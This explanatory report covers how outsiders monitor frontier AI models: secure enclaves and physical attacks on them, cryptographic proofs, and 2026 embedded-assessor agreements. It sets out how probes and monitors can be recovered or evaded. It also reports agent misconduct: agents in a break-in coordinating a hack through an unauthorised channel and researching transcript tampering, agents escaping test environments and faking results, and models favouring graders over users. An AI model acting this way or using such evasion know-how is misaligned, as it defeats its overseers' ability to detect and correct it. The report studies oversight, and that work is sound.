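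The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The procedure is less than four months old, so developers and vendors have had little time to learn how strictly the Commission will interpret "adequate" access.

US state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similarly based on published safety plans and incident reports. Apollo argues that models' awareness of tests could undermine the aims of both laws. Neither law gives a commercial vendor a right to a model's internals.

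### When the developer controls the interface

A vendor with a contract for structured access still depends on the developer's honesty. The developer could run the vendor's probe on a safer model than the one customers use, exclude some conversations from the probe's input, or reject inconvenient jobs as security risks.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official test, and reduced emissions only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the machine throughout.

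A partial remedy is to give every model a version number, which can be arbitrary so that it reveals nothing about the design. If the vendor and the bank that uses the model both see the same number, the developer can't swap models without lying. A digital fingerprint of the weights is more precise, because it changes if any weight changes. But the developer calculates the fingerprint and could report the right one while running a different model.

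The vendor can also send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the replies. A large difference would be suspicious but not conclusive, because small details of how a model runs can change its behaviour. Matching replies would suggest that the vendor has access to the same model as customers, but would be little evidence that the activations were genuine.

Staged conversations are a better check for missing traffic. Suppose the developer hides a random 10% of conversations from the monitor. If the vendor sends 50 staged conversations through ordinary accounts and looks for each one in the monitor's log, the chance that none is missing is

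$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

This works only if the developer can't recognise the staged conversations. It would also miss a developer that hid only a few especially embarrassing cases.

A vendor can easily tell when a developer refuses to run a job, but it is hard to get the refusal reversed. A contract can require the developer to give a reason for each job it rejects, and let the vendor publish the number of rejections. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have little bargaining power under voluntary agreements, because a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away.

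One proposal is a neutral intermediary that sees both the developer's and the monitoring vendor's secrets and tells each only what it needs to know. The intermediary could confirm which model ran without showing the vendor the weights, and check the vendor's code without showing the developer the tests. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Secure hardware could do part of the intermediary's job by producing signed evidence of which code ran.

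## Secure enclaves: running a monitor that neither side can copy

A vendor's probe and a developer's activations have to be on the same machine for the probe to run. The developer won't put its weights on the vendor's machine, and the vendor doesn't want its probe on the developer's, where engineers could read it and train a model to evade it. Each side also wants a result it can trust, which requires knowing which model, probe and texts produced it. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected area that shields code and data from the machine's operator, could in principle meet all of these needs.

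According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an enclave should provide privacy and veracity. Privacy means that whoever runs the computer can't see the data on it. Veracity means that they can't secretly run a different program, or the right program on different data, and send back false results.

### How two parties come to trust one machine

For a developer and a vendor that want to run a probe together, the procedure goes like this:

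1. At the factory, the maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. One party starts the enclave. Each layer of software computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip then signs a report containing the hashes, the new public key and a random number that the requester has just supplied, which shows that the report isn't an old one. This signed report is the attestation.
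4. The developer and the vendor each check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. If any hash differs, they send nothing.
5. The developer encrypts its weights and the vendor encrypts its probe and test transcripts. Each sends the encrypted files with a decryption key that only this enclave can unlock.
6. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the model and applies the probe. The chip keeps everything in memory encrypted with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
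7. Only the agreed results leave, such as one score per transcript. In the version that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attestable Audits*, the enclave also issues a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

The fourth step is of little use unless the vendor knows what software the hashes stand for. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be open source, with a build process that produces an identical file every time. The vendor can then build it and calculate the expected hashes, or ask someone it trusts to do so. The software also has to be safe. If it allows remote login, for example, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the hashes.

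The developer may want to hide the weights and some of the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues suggest that the developer show the vendor most of the code and black out the rest. A program in the enclave then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list could include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but not one that sends data out of the enclave. The vendor can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

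None of this limits what someone can work out from the agreed results. The developer has the weights, so it can calculate the activation vector $h_t$ for any token. If it also sees the score $p_t$ of a linear probe, it has one equation about the probe:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = w \cdot h_t + b$$

With 10,000 coefficients in $w$, the developer could recover the whole probe from the exact scores of about 10,001 suitable tokens, or a few long conversations. The scores should therefore go only to the vendor. The developer must still receive some alarms to act on them, and each alarm reveals a little about the probe, though far less than an exact score.

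### The price of encryption on GPUs

Large language models need GPUs, but early enclaves worked only on ordinary processors. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside enclaves. The GPU relies on an enclave on the main processor, built with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and the machine encrypts data passing between the GPU and that enclave. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt traffic between GPUs.

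Three benchmarks, run under different conditions, report very different performance overheads. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, kept swapping models in and out of one H100, which meant encrypting each model repeatedly. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, kept a single model loaded. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tuned their software for confidential mode.

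| Benchmark | Setup | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, several models in turn | 31% to 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, a model with 7 billion parameters | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, a model with 30 billion parameters | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, a model with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, the same model | About 3% |

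The table gives each loss as a share of the normal speed. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower speed in confidential mode, so they report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%. Their users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they explain its cause. The delay comes from communicating with the GPU, which calculates as fast as usual. Each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 millionths of a second longer in confidential mode. A test program that sent 181 instructions for each step of text generation took 2.4 times as long as usual. When the researchers recorded all 181 as one package, the step took only 4% longer than usual. Standard software that doesn't do this loses 30% to 40% of its speed.

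A probe should therefore add little overhead if it runs on the GPU as part of the recorded package. A probe that sent activations back to the main processor after every token could bring back much of the delay. The benchmarks measured models without monitors, so they don't directly show the overhead for a monitored model. A vendor would also struggle to find out why its probe was slow, because NVIDIA's tools for tracing a program's timing turn off automatically in confidential mode.

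### Three trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a model in an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old and small open model, stood in for the developer's secret model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the evaluator's secret test. Agreeing on the job and running it took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that time.

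Schnabl and colleagues used a larger model but no GPU. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second. The same number of processor cores produced 2.04 without an enclave, and an ordinary GPU produced 202, so nearly all of the slowness came from the lack of a GPU. The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

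In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. It is a small model in its family, though Google describes it as frontier-class. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context.

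Google doesn't disclose the model's size, but the GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. The technical report gives no test scores, and its overhead figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA's 2023 material, not from the trial. The trial shows that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into one enclave, which may have been the harder part. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such work more than computing does.

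The setup fell short of its own design in three ways. First, some of Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not have all of the code inspected or checked against the agreed list. Second, the enclave's operating system had open source code and published hashes, but outsiders couldn't rebuild it to confirm the hashes because each build used private signing keys. Third, Google developed the model and hosted the enclave, and its own services also signed and verified the attestation.

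OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated both the 2024 and 2026 trials. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among PySyft's early funders. The US standards agency NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined to run evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's secrets.

All three trials scored a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts and ended after one batch. None of them involved reading activations. In principle, a probe would add only a little code to the enclave, but a monitor has to run for months across all the machines that serve the model, and restart with new weights at every release. Asad and Grunseid ran models with up to 397 billion parameters in confidential mode, and their results for the 229-billion-parameter model show that confidential mode needn't be too slow for this.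 Trask and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many machines.

### What a signed result proves

Suppose a vendor receives a signed record that a probe raised 12 alarms on 2,000 transcripts. If the hardware is sound, the record proves that a particular program, model file and probe produced this result from those transcripts, so the developer can't have swapped the model halfway through or deleted alarms afterwards.

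The record doesn't show that customers use the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues propose a second enclave to show this. The first enclave publishes its signed audit result, including the model's hash, in a public log. The second serves customers and loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each customer gets a signed statement linking the reply to the audited model. When an audit uses a compressed copy, an enclave can also certify that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

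According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's commercial confidential inference service already runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions it has approved. If that list included a monitor, a customer such as a bank could check that the monitor was loaded before sending a prompt. Customers of closed models normally can't check this.

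However, the bank would learn this only about its own conversations. A developer could run its internal agents, or traffic from its less careful customers, on machines outside the enclave. Whoever starts an enclave can also turn it off. A vendor could ask for the signed records to be numbered consecutively so that it would notice missing ones, but it couldn't tell whether a gap came from a power cut or from a developer hiding something.

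A signature also doesn't improve the test. If a probe has learned to detect test files rather than detect cheating, its results will be meaningless even when the signature is valid. And a developer can ignore a genuine alarm, though publishing the result would at least make it hard to deny that the alarm existed.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small piece of hardware that sits between a computer's memory and the motherboard and lets the attacker watch encrypted data pass by. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the encryption turns the same value in the same place in memory into the same scrambled data every time. An attacker who collects enough of the resulting patterns can work out secret keys.

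The worst key to lose is the one that signs attestations. Anyone who has it can run any software on an unprotected machine and produce a genuinely signed report that approved software is running in an enclave. WireTap extracted such a key from an older type of Intel enclave in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The attack then used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network as a trusted machine.

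WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published at the end of October, works on the newer DDR5, so it affects the Intel and AMD technologies that GPU enclaves depend on. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they used attestation keys taken from fully updated machines to run unprotected AI workloads that passed NVIDIA's checks. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, but the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

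SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories. Both companies treat attacks that need this kind of physical access as outside what they promise their products will stop, so a customer can't expect a software update to fix them. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists several flaws from 2023 to 2025 that can be exploited with software alone, including HyperTheft, which was used to extract a model's weights. Chip makers can often patch such flaws. An attestation includes the chip's firmware version, so the developer and the vendor can refuse any machine that lacks the patch, but this check doesn't catch a key stolen from a fully updated machine.

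### When the developer owns the machine

A physical attack requires access to a guarded data centre, but a developer that hosts the enclave already has that access and controls the operating system. It could extract the signing key, read the vendor's probe and prompts, and sign whatever results it liked. After TEE.fail, a determined host may not need the chip maker's help to do this, which would weaken Trask and colleagues' argument that an enclave is safe unless the host and the maker collude.

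Google's trial had this weakness, since it used Intel TDX on Google's cloud to test Google's model. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with it, which would have required several employees to commit fraud to read some test prompts. Carelessness is a much more common problem. Trask and colleagues cite research finding signs that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. An enclave on the developer's own premises still prevents the developer from accidentally copying prompts into its training data. It offers much less protection against a company with a scandal to hide, which is when independent monitoring matters most.

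Moving the machine to the vendor's building reverses the problem, because the vendor could then extract the weights. A neutral host has no obvious reason to favour either side, but it has physical access to both sides' secrets, so it must be trustworthy too. WireTap recommends that enclave networks stop letting anyone add a machine and require permission instead. For AI monitoring, that would mean a short list of data centres with known owners, guards and inspections. A large cloud company could qualify, unless it also develops models or has invested in a company that does.

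Neutral hosting conflicts with weight security because it puts another copy of the weights in a different building, outside the isolated network that the draft SL5 standard would require. A compromise would be to leave the machine at the developer's site, in a locked cage with seals and cameras that the vendor controls, similar to those nuclear inspectors use. A cage is practical for a few machines that rerun a random sample of conversations, but hardly for every server that handles customer requests.

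Another option is to run the same test on hardware from two manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to steal. If each manufacturer's hardware has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other, the chance that a false result passes on both is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one leaks the weights or the probe rises from 5% to 9.75%.

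### Proofs instead of hardware

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can then prove that the committed model generated that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, regardless of who owns the machine that ran the model.

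Such proofs have become much faster. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6 cents. The proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

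Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg says it has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, though, each proof checks only one generated token. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal system needs to process the same prompt.

Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86% of the time. A vendor would probably have to refit its probe to that version, and customers would have to use the same version for the proof to cover what they receive. Song, an independent researcher, instead checks random samples of the calculations the real service performed. Proving one response from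 a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and at the default settings a developer could skip almost half of the work without being caught.

A more basic limitation for a monitoring vendor is that a proof may not hide the vendor's probe from the developer. The developer has to run the calculation to prove it, so if the probe is part of the calculation, the developer sees it. The proof still keeps the weights secret and shows that the result is correct.

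Secure multi-party computation protects both secrets. The two sides calculate a result together while each sees only scrambled versions of the other's numbers. For a linear probe, the developer can run the model normally and use this technique only for the last step, $w \cdot h$. A helper gives the developer a random vector $a$ and a random number $r$, and gives the vendor $b$ and $s$, chosen so that $r + s = a \cdot b$. The developer sends $u = h - a$, and the vendor sends $v = w - b$. Then

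$$w \cdot h = \underbrace{(v \cdot a + r)}_{\text{developer calculates}} + \underbrace{(v \cdot u + b \cdot u + s)}_{\text{vendor calculates}}$$

The numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so $u$ and $v$ look like noise to the side that receives them. Adding the two halves gives the probe's raw score. This takes very little computing, but at 8 bytes per number the developer would send 80 kilobytes for every token, four times as much as the raw activations. Stolen weights would also be easy to hide in that much random-looking data. The developer could feed in activations from a different model, since nothing in the calculation shows where $h$ came from.

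Running the whole model this way would hide the activations from both sides, but it is far beyond current methods for large models. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the delay by about a quarter compared with the best earlier system of its type. That result was for BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million parameters, processing a text of 128 tokens. The system's security also assumes that both sides follow the protocol.

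| Method | Largest model reached in this work | Hides the weights | Hides the probe from the developer | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 397 billion parameters (speed test only) | Yes | Yes | The chip's maker and the host |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 400 billion | Yes | No | Mathematics |
| Multi-party computation of the whole model | About 0.34 billion | Yes | Yes | Both sides following the rules |

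A vendor could avoid the weakness of proofs by revealing its probe late. The developer would first commit to the model and to a day's conversations. The vendor would then pick some of those conversations at random and hand over the probe, and the developer would return the scores with a proof. The developer could no longer train that model against the probe, although the vendor should assume that the next model will have been trained against it. At Sable's speed, proving one conversation in 1,000 would add 4% to 5% to the developer's computing. This method could audit past traffic, even on the developer's own machines, but it couldn't stop a trading agent before it placed an unauthorised trade.

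## Outside assessors inside AI companies: the terms agreed in 2026

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer, but not why staff switched a monitor off or ignored its alarms. An outsider has to read internal records and talk to the people involved to find that out. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer's offices and systems. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to several such assessments in the autumn of 2026, on quite different terms.

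An embedded assessment relies on people, devices and contracts to protect the model, whereas an interface limits the operations an outsider can run and an enclave uses encryption. The developer typically supplies the assessors' computers, and a contract sets out what they may see and publish. Readers of the assessors' report get no signed record of what ran, so they have to trust the assessors, who have to trust that the developer showed them the right files.

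Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded assessors, unlike other outsiders, can watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying it, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Most of this doesn't require access to the model's activations. Embedded assessors can also find out whether anyone responds when a monitor detects that a model is misbehaving.

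Timing is another reason to work from inside. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports this. It describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator would also have needed access to that prototype, which working inside the company doesn't guarantee.

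### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to embed outside evaluators in the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee level" access. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Elon Musk, another rival, also backed the idea.

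Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In this set of voluntary commitments, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In that update, published on 15 October, Anthropic also announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November.

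Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors under the Accord by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before those standards are settled.

OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But Altman promised more than the Accord requires. An evaluator could satisfy the Accord with much less access than an employee has. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is backing away from it.

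### Six agreements compared

The companies and assessors have published some of their terms but not others. The first table covers the work itself:

| Agreement | Length | Staff | Access | Activations included? | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Six | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Unknown | The public, through two reports |
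| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unknown | Unknown | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Yes | OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI and METR | Unknown | Unknown | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | Unknown | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Not in the published list | OpenAI and the public |
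| Anthropic and METR | Unknown | Six | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Unknown | The public |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Unknown | Unknown | Comparable to an employee's, under Anthropic's general description | Unknown | Unknown |

The second covers the conditions:

| Agreement | Payment to the assessor | Who approves staff | Redactions | Limits on publishing | Route for disputes |
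|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence to use what employees say | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Goodfire plans to publish some findings | Unknown |
| OpenAI and METR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
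| OpenAI and Transluce | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | No results about internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| Anthropic and METR | None | Unknown | Anthropic may require them within set categories | Anthropic has no veto | Unknown; METR may criticise redactions in public |
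| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic pays | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of the unknown terms may be the same for all of OpenAI's assessors, because OpenAI has general protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Goodfire's agreement is the only one of the six that plainly includes reading a model's internals. METR may also be able to do this at Anthropic, where its access roughly matches that of the company's risk teams, but that depends on what those teams can see. Apollo may get an indirect view at OpenAI, because the company's monitor for internal traffic starts with activation probes. Apollo could examine what the probes flagged without receiving any activations. That would help answer one of Apollo's four questions, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls.

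METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and can run experiments to bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI and METR have only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors. Studying one run in depth is a sensible start, but finding no misbehaviour in it wouldn't show that OpenAI's other models are safe. For example, the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in might have come from a run outside the assessment.

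Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". These disclosures can't supply the missing evidence, but they make it harder for a developer to restrict an assessment and then present it as thorough.

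### The models Transluce can't write about

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. If OpenAI's tests reliably caught deception in a released model but missed it in a newer internal one, Transluce could publish only the favourable result.

OpenAI's leadership would still hear about the failure, but customers and governments would have to rely on OpenAI to tell them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. The committee also hears disputes, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. It is meant to be independent of the company's managers, but it is part of OpenAI's foundation.

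The ban would cover a model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, the kind embedded assessors are supposed to help with. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep its unreleased models secret from rivals, but Transluce could report that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unnamed internal model without revealing what the model can do or how OpenAI trained it. A case-by-case right to redact details of a model's abilities and training would protect those secrets and still let the public learn about the failure. The published terms leave open whether the ban ends if OpenAI later releases the model.

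This is only a pilot, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce may have a stronger bargaining position by then, especially if the first report shows that the ban left out something important.

### What employees say to Apollo

Embedded assessors can talk to employees, but Apollo can't simply publish what it hears. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo then has three options:

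1. It can look for independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs, and publish that.
2. It can ask OpenAI to attest formally that the engineer's account is correct, then publish the account.
3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

The rule has some advantages. The engineer might be wrong or repeating a rumour, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than a casual remark. A formal statement would also embarrass OpenAI more if it later turned out to be false.

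The third option protects the public least. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something but not that a monitor had been off. A company with one serious failure to hide might be willing to let readers know it had declined. How well the rule works will therefore depend on whether Apollo can also search the logs freely enough to confirm what it hears.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to assessors, and recent firings at OpenAI may discourage them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was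 how Korbak had communicated with METR. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) concludes from the case that companies can't be left to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and so came to the case with a strong view.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, its engineers now have reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo. Clear written rules on what employees may discuss would help both sides. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, but a promise not to punish staff for sharing would protect them more.

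### Goodfire's work for OpenAI

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's main aims are to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment. OpenAI's researchers will use the results to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but the terms don't include a commitment to a public verdict on OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

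It makes sense for Goodfire to report mainly to OpenAI. If it finds that a model has started to cheat halfway through a training run, OpenAI's engineers need to know the same day, and a public report four months later would be too late. But this means the only agreement that clearly gives access to a model's internals was designed mainly to inform the developer. Apollo and Transluce, which plan public reports, have no published right to see activations.

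OpenAI could close that gap without giving anyone else access to the weights. For example, it could let Goodfire run tests that Apollo chooses and report the results to both OpenAI and Apollo. Apollo would then have to trust Goodfire's methods, and Goodfire would need permission to share findings with someone other than its client. Goodfire may want such a role, since it reportedly turned down OpenAI's approach to buy it because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

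### What investigators learned in six days

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can do with limited access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to the copy published by Redwood Research (2026).

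The three of them spent at most 18 working days at OpenAI (up to six days each), while Apollo's six staff will have about 500 between them over four months.

The investigators found that OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. OpenAI allowed METR to publish this finding, along with the agents' research on tampering with their transcripts. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

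The main weakness was that the investigators had only transcripts and couldn't run the prototype behind most of the activity. They could look for patterns in what the agents did but couldn't run experiments to test why. For example, the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. With access to the prototype, investigators could have repeatedly replayed the moment before an agent tried to edit its transcript, with and without the messages that suggested there was a scorer. If, hypothetically, the agent tried to edit its transcript in 40 of 100 runs with those messages and 5 of 100 without them, the belief would probably be a cause.

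Readers of a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised this limitation. One commenter wrote that the missing model was responsible for 95% of the activity, and objected that the investigators had used AI to analyse the transcripts, including a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If that model had been covering for the other agents, it could have misled the investigators. Another reader replied that OpenAI had twice let the team come back for more information. The return visits count in OpenAI's favour, but they couldn't make up for the missing model, which nobody could run.

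METR has since asked for stronger rights. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against users' intentions. It wants companies to investigate the worst incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

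METR's November agreement with OpenAI meets part of this request, because it lets METR experiment on a model from the selected training run. But the agreement is for a planned assessment, and its published terms give METR no right to the model behind the next incident, which OpenAI might have shut down or replaced by the time METR asked. A rule that developers must preserve such models for investigators would solve this, but developers would have to store some weights for longer and keep them secure.

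Earlier work at OpenAI also shows why investigators want to run more than the final version of a model. Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions. Researchers can measure such a trend only by comparing versions from different stages of training.

### When readers can't see the evidence

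METR had much deeper access when it studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they hid.

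Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a strong reason here because a full explanation of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could help a competitor do the same, and faster progress elsewhere might increase the risks that METR was assessing. A report on missed alarms would probably reveal fewer useful methods, so it should need fewer redactions.

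The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but they can't see it. Anthropic's staff made all the judgement calls in its own audits, so having an outside organisation make some of them is still an improvement.

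METR had little access at OpenAI in August but could publish most of what mattered, while at Anthropic it had deep access but had to leave out most of its best evidence. The subjects of the inquiries explain some of the difference, since the Hugging Face break-in was already public. But a developer that grants an assessor more access also has more to redact, so deeper access doesn't always give readers more evidence.

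It is also unclear how much Anthropic can redact. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the October terms in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as limiting redactions to "narrow" categories that it defined in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged communications and information about model architecture. But METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, though that assessment may have had separate terms. Under the October terms, Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

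The October terms nonetheless give METR more freedom than it had earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought. METR wrote each company a private report and could disclose non-public information only with that company's approval. In October, Anthropic agreed that METR would publish unless Anthropic required a redaction.

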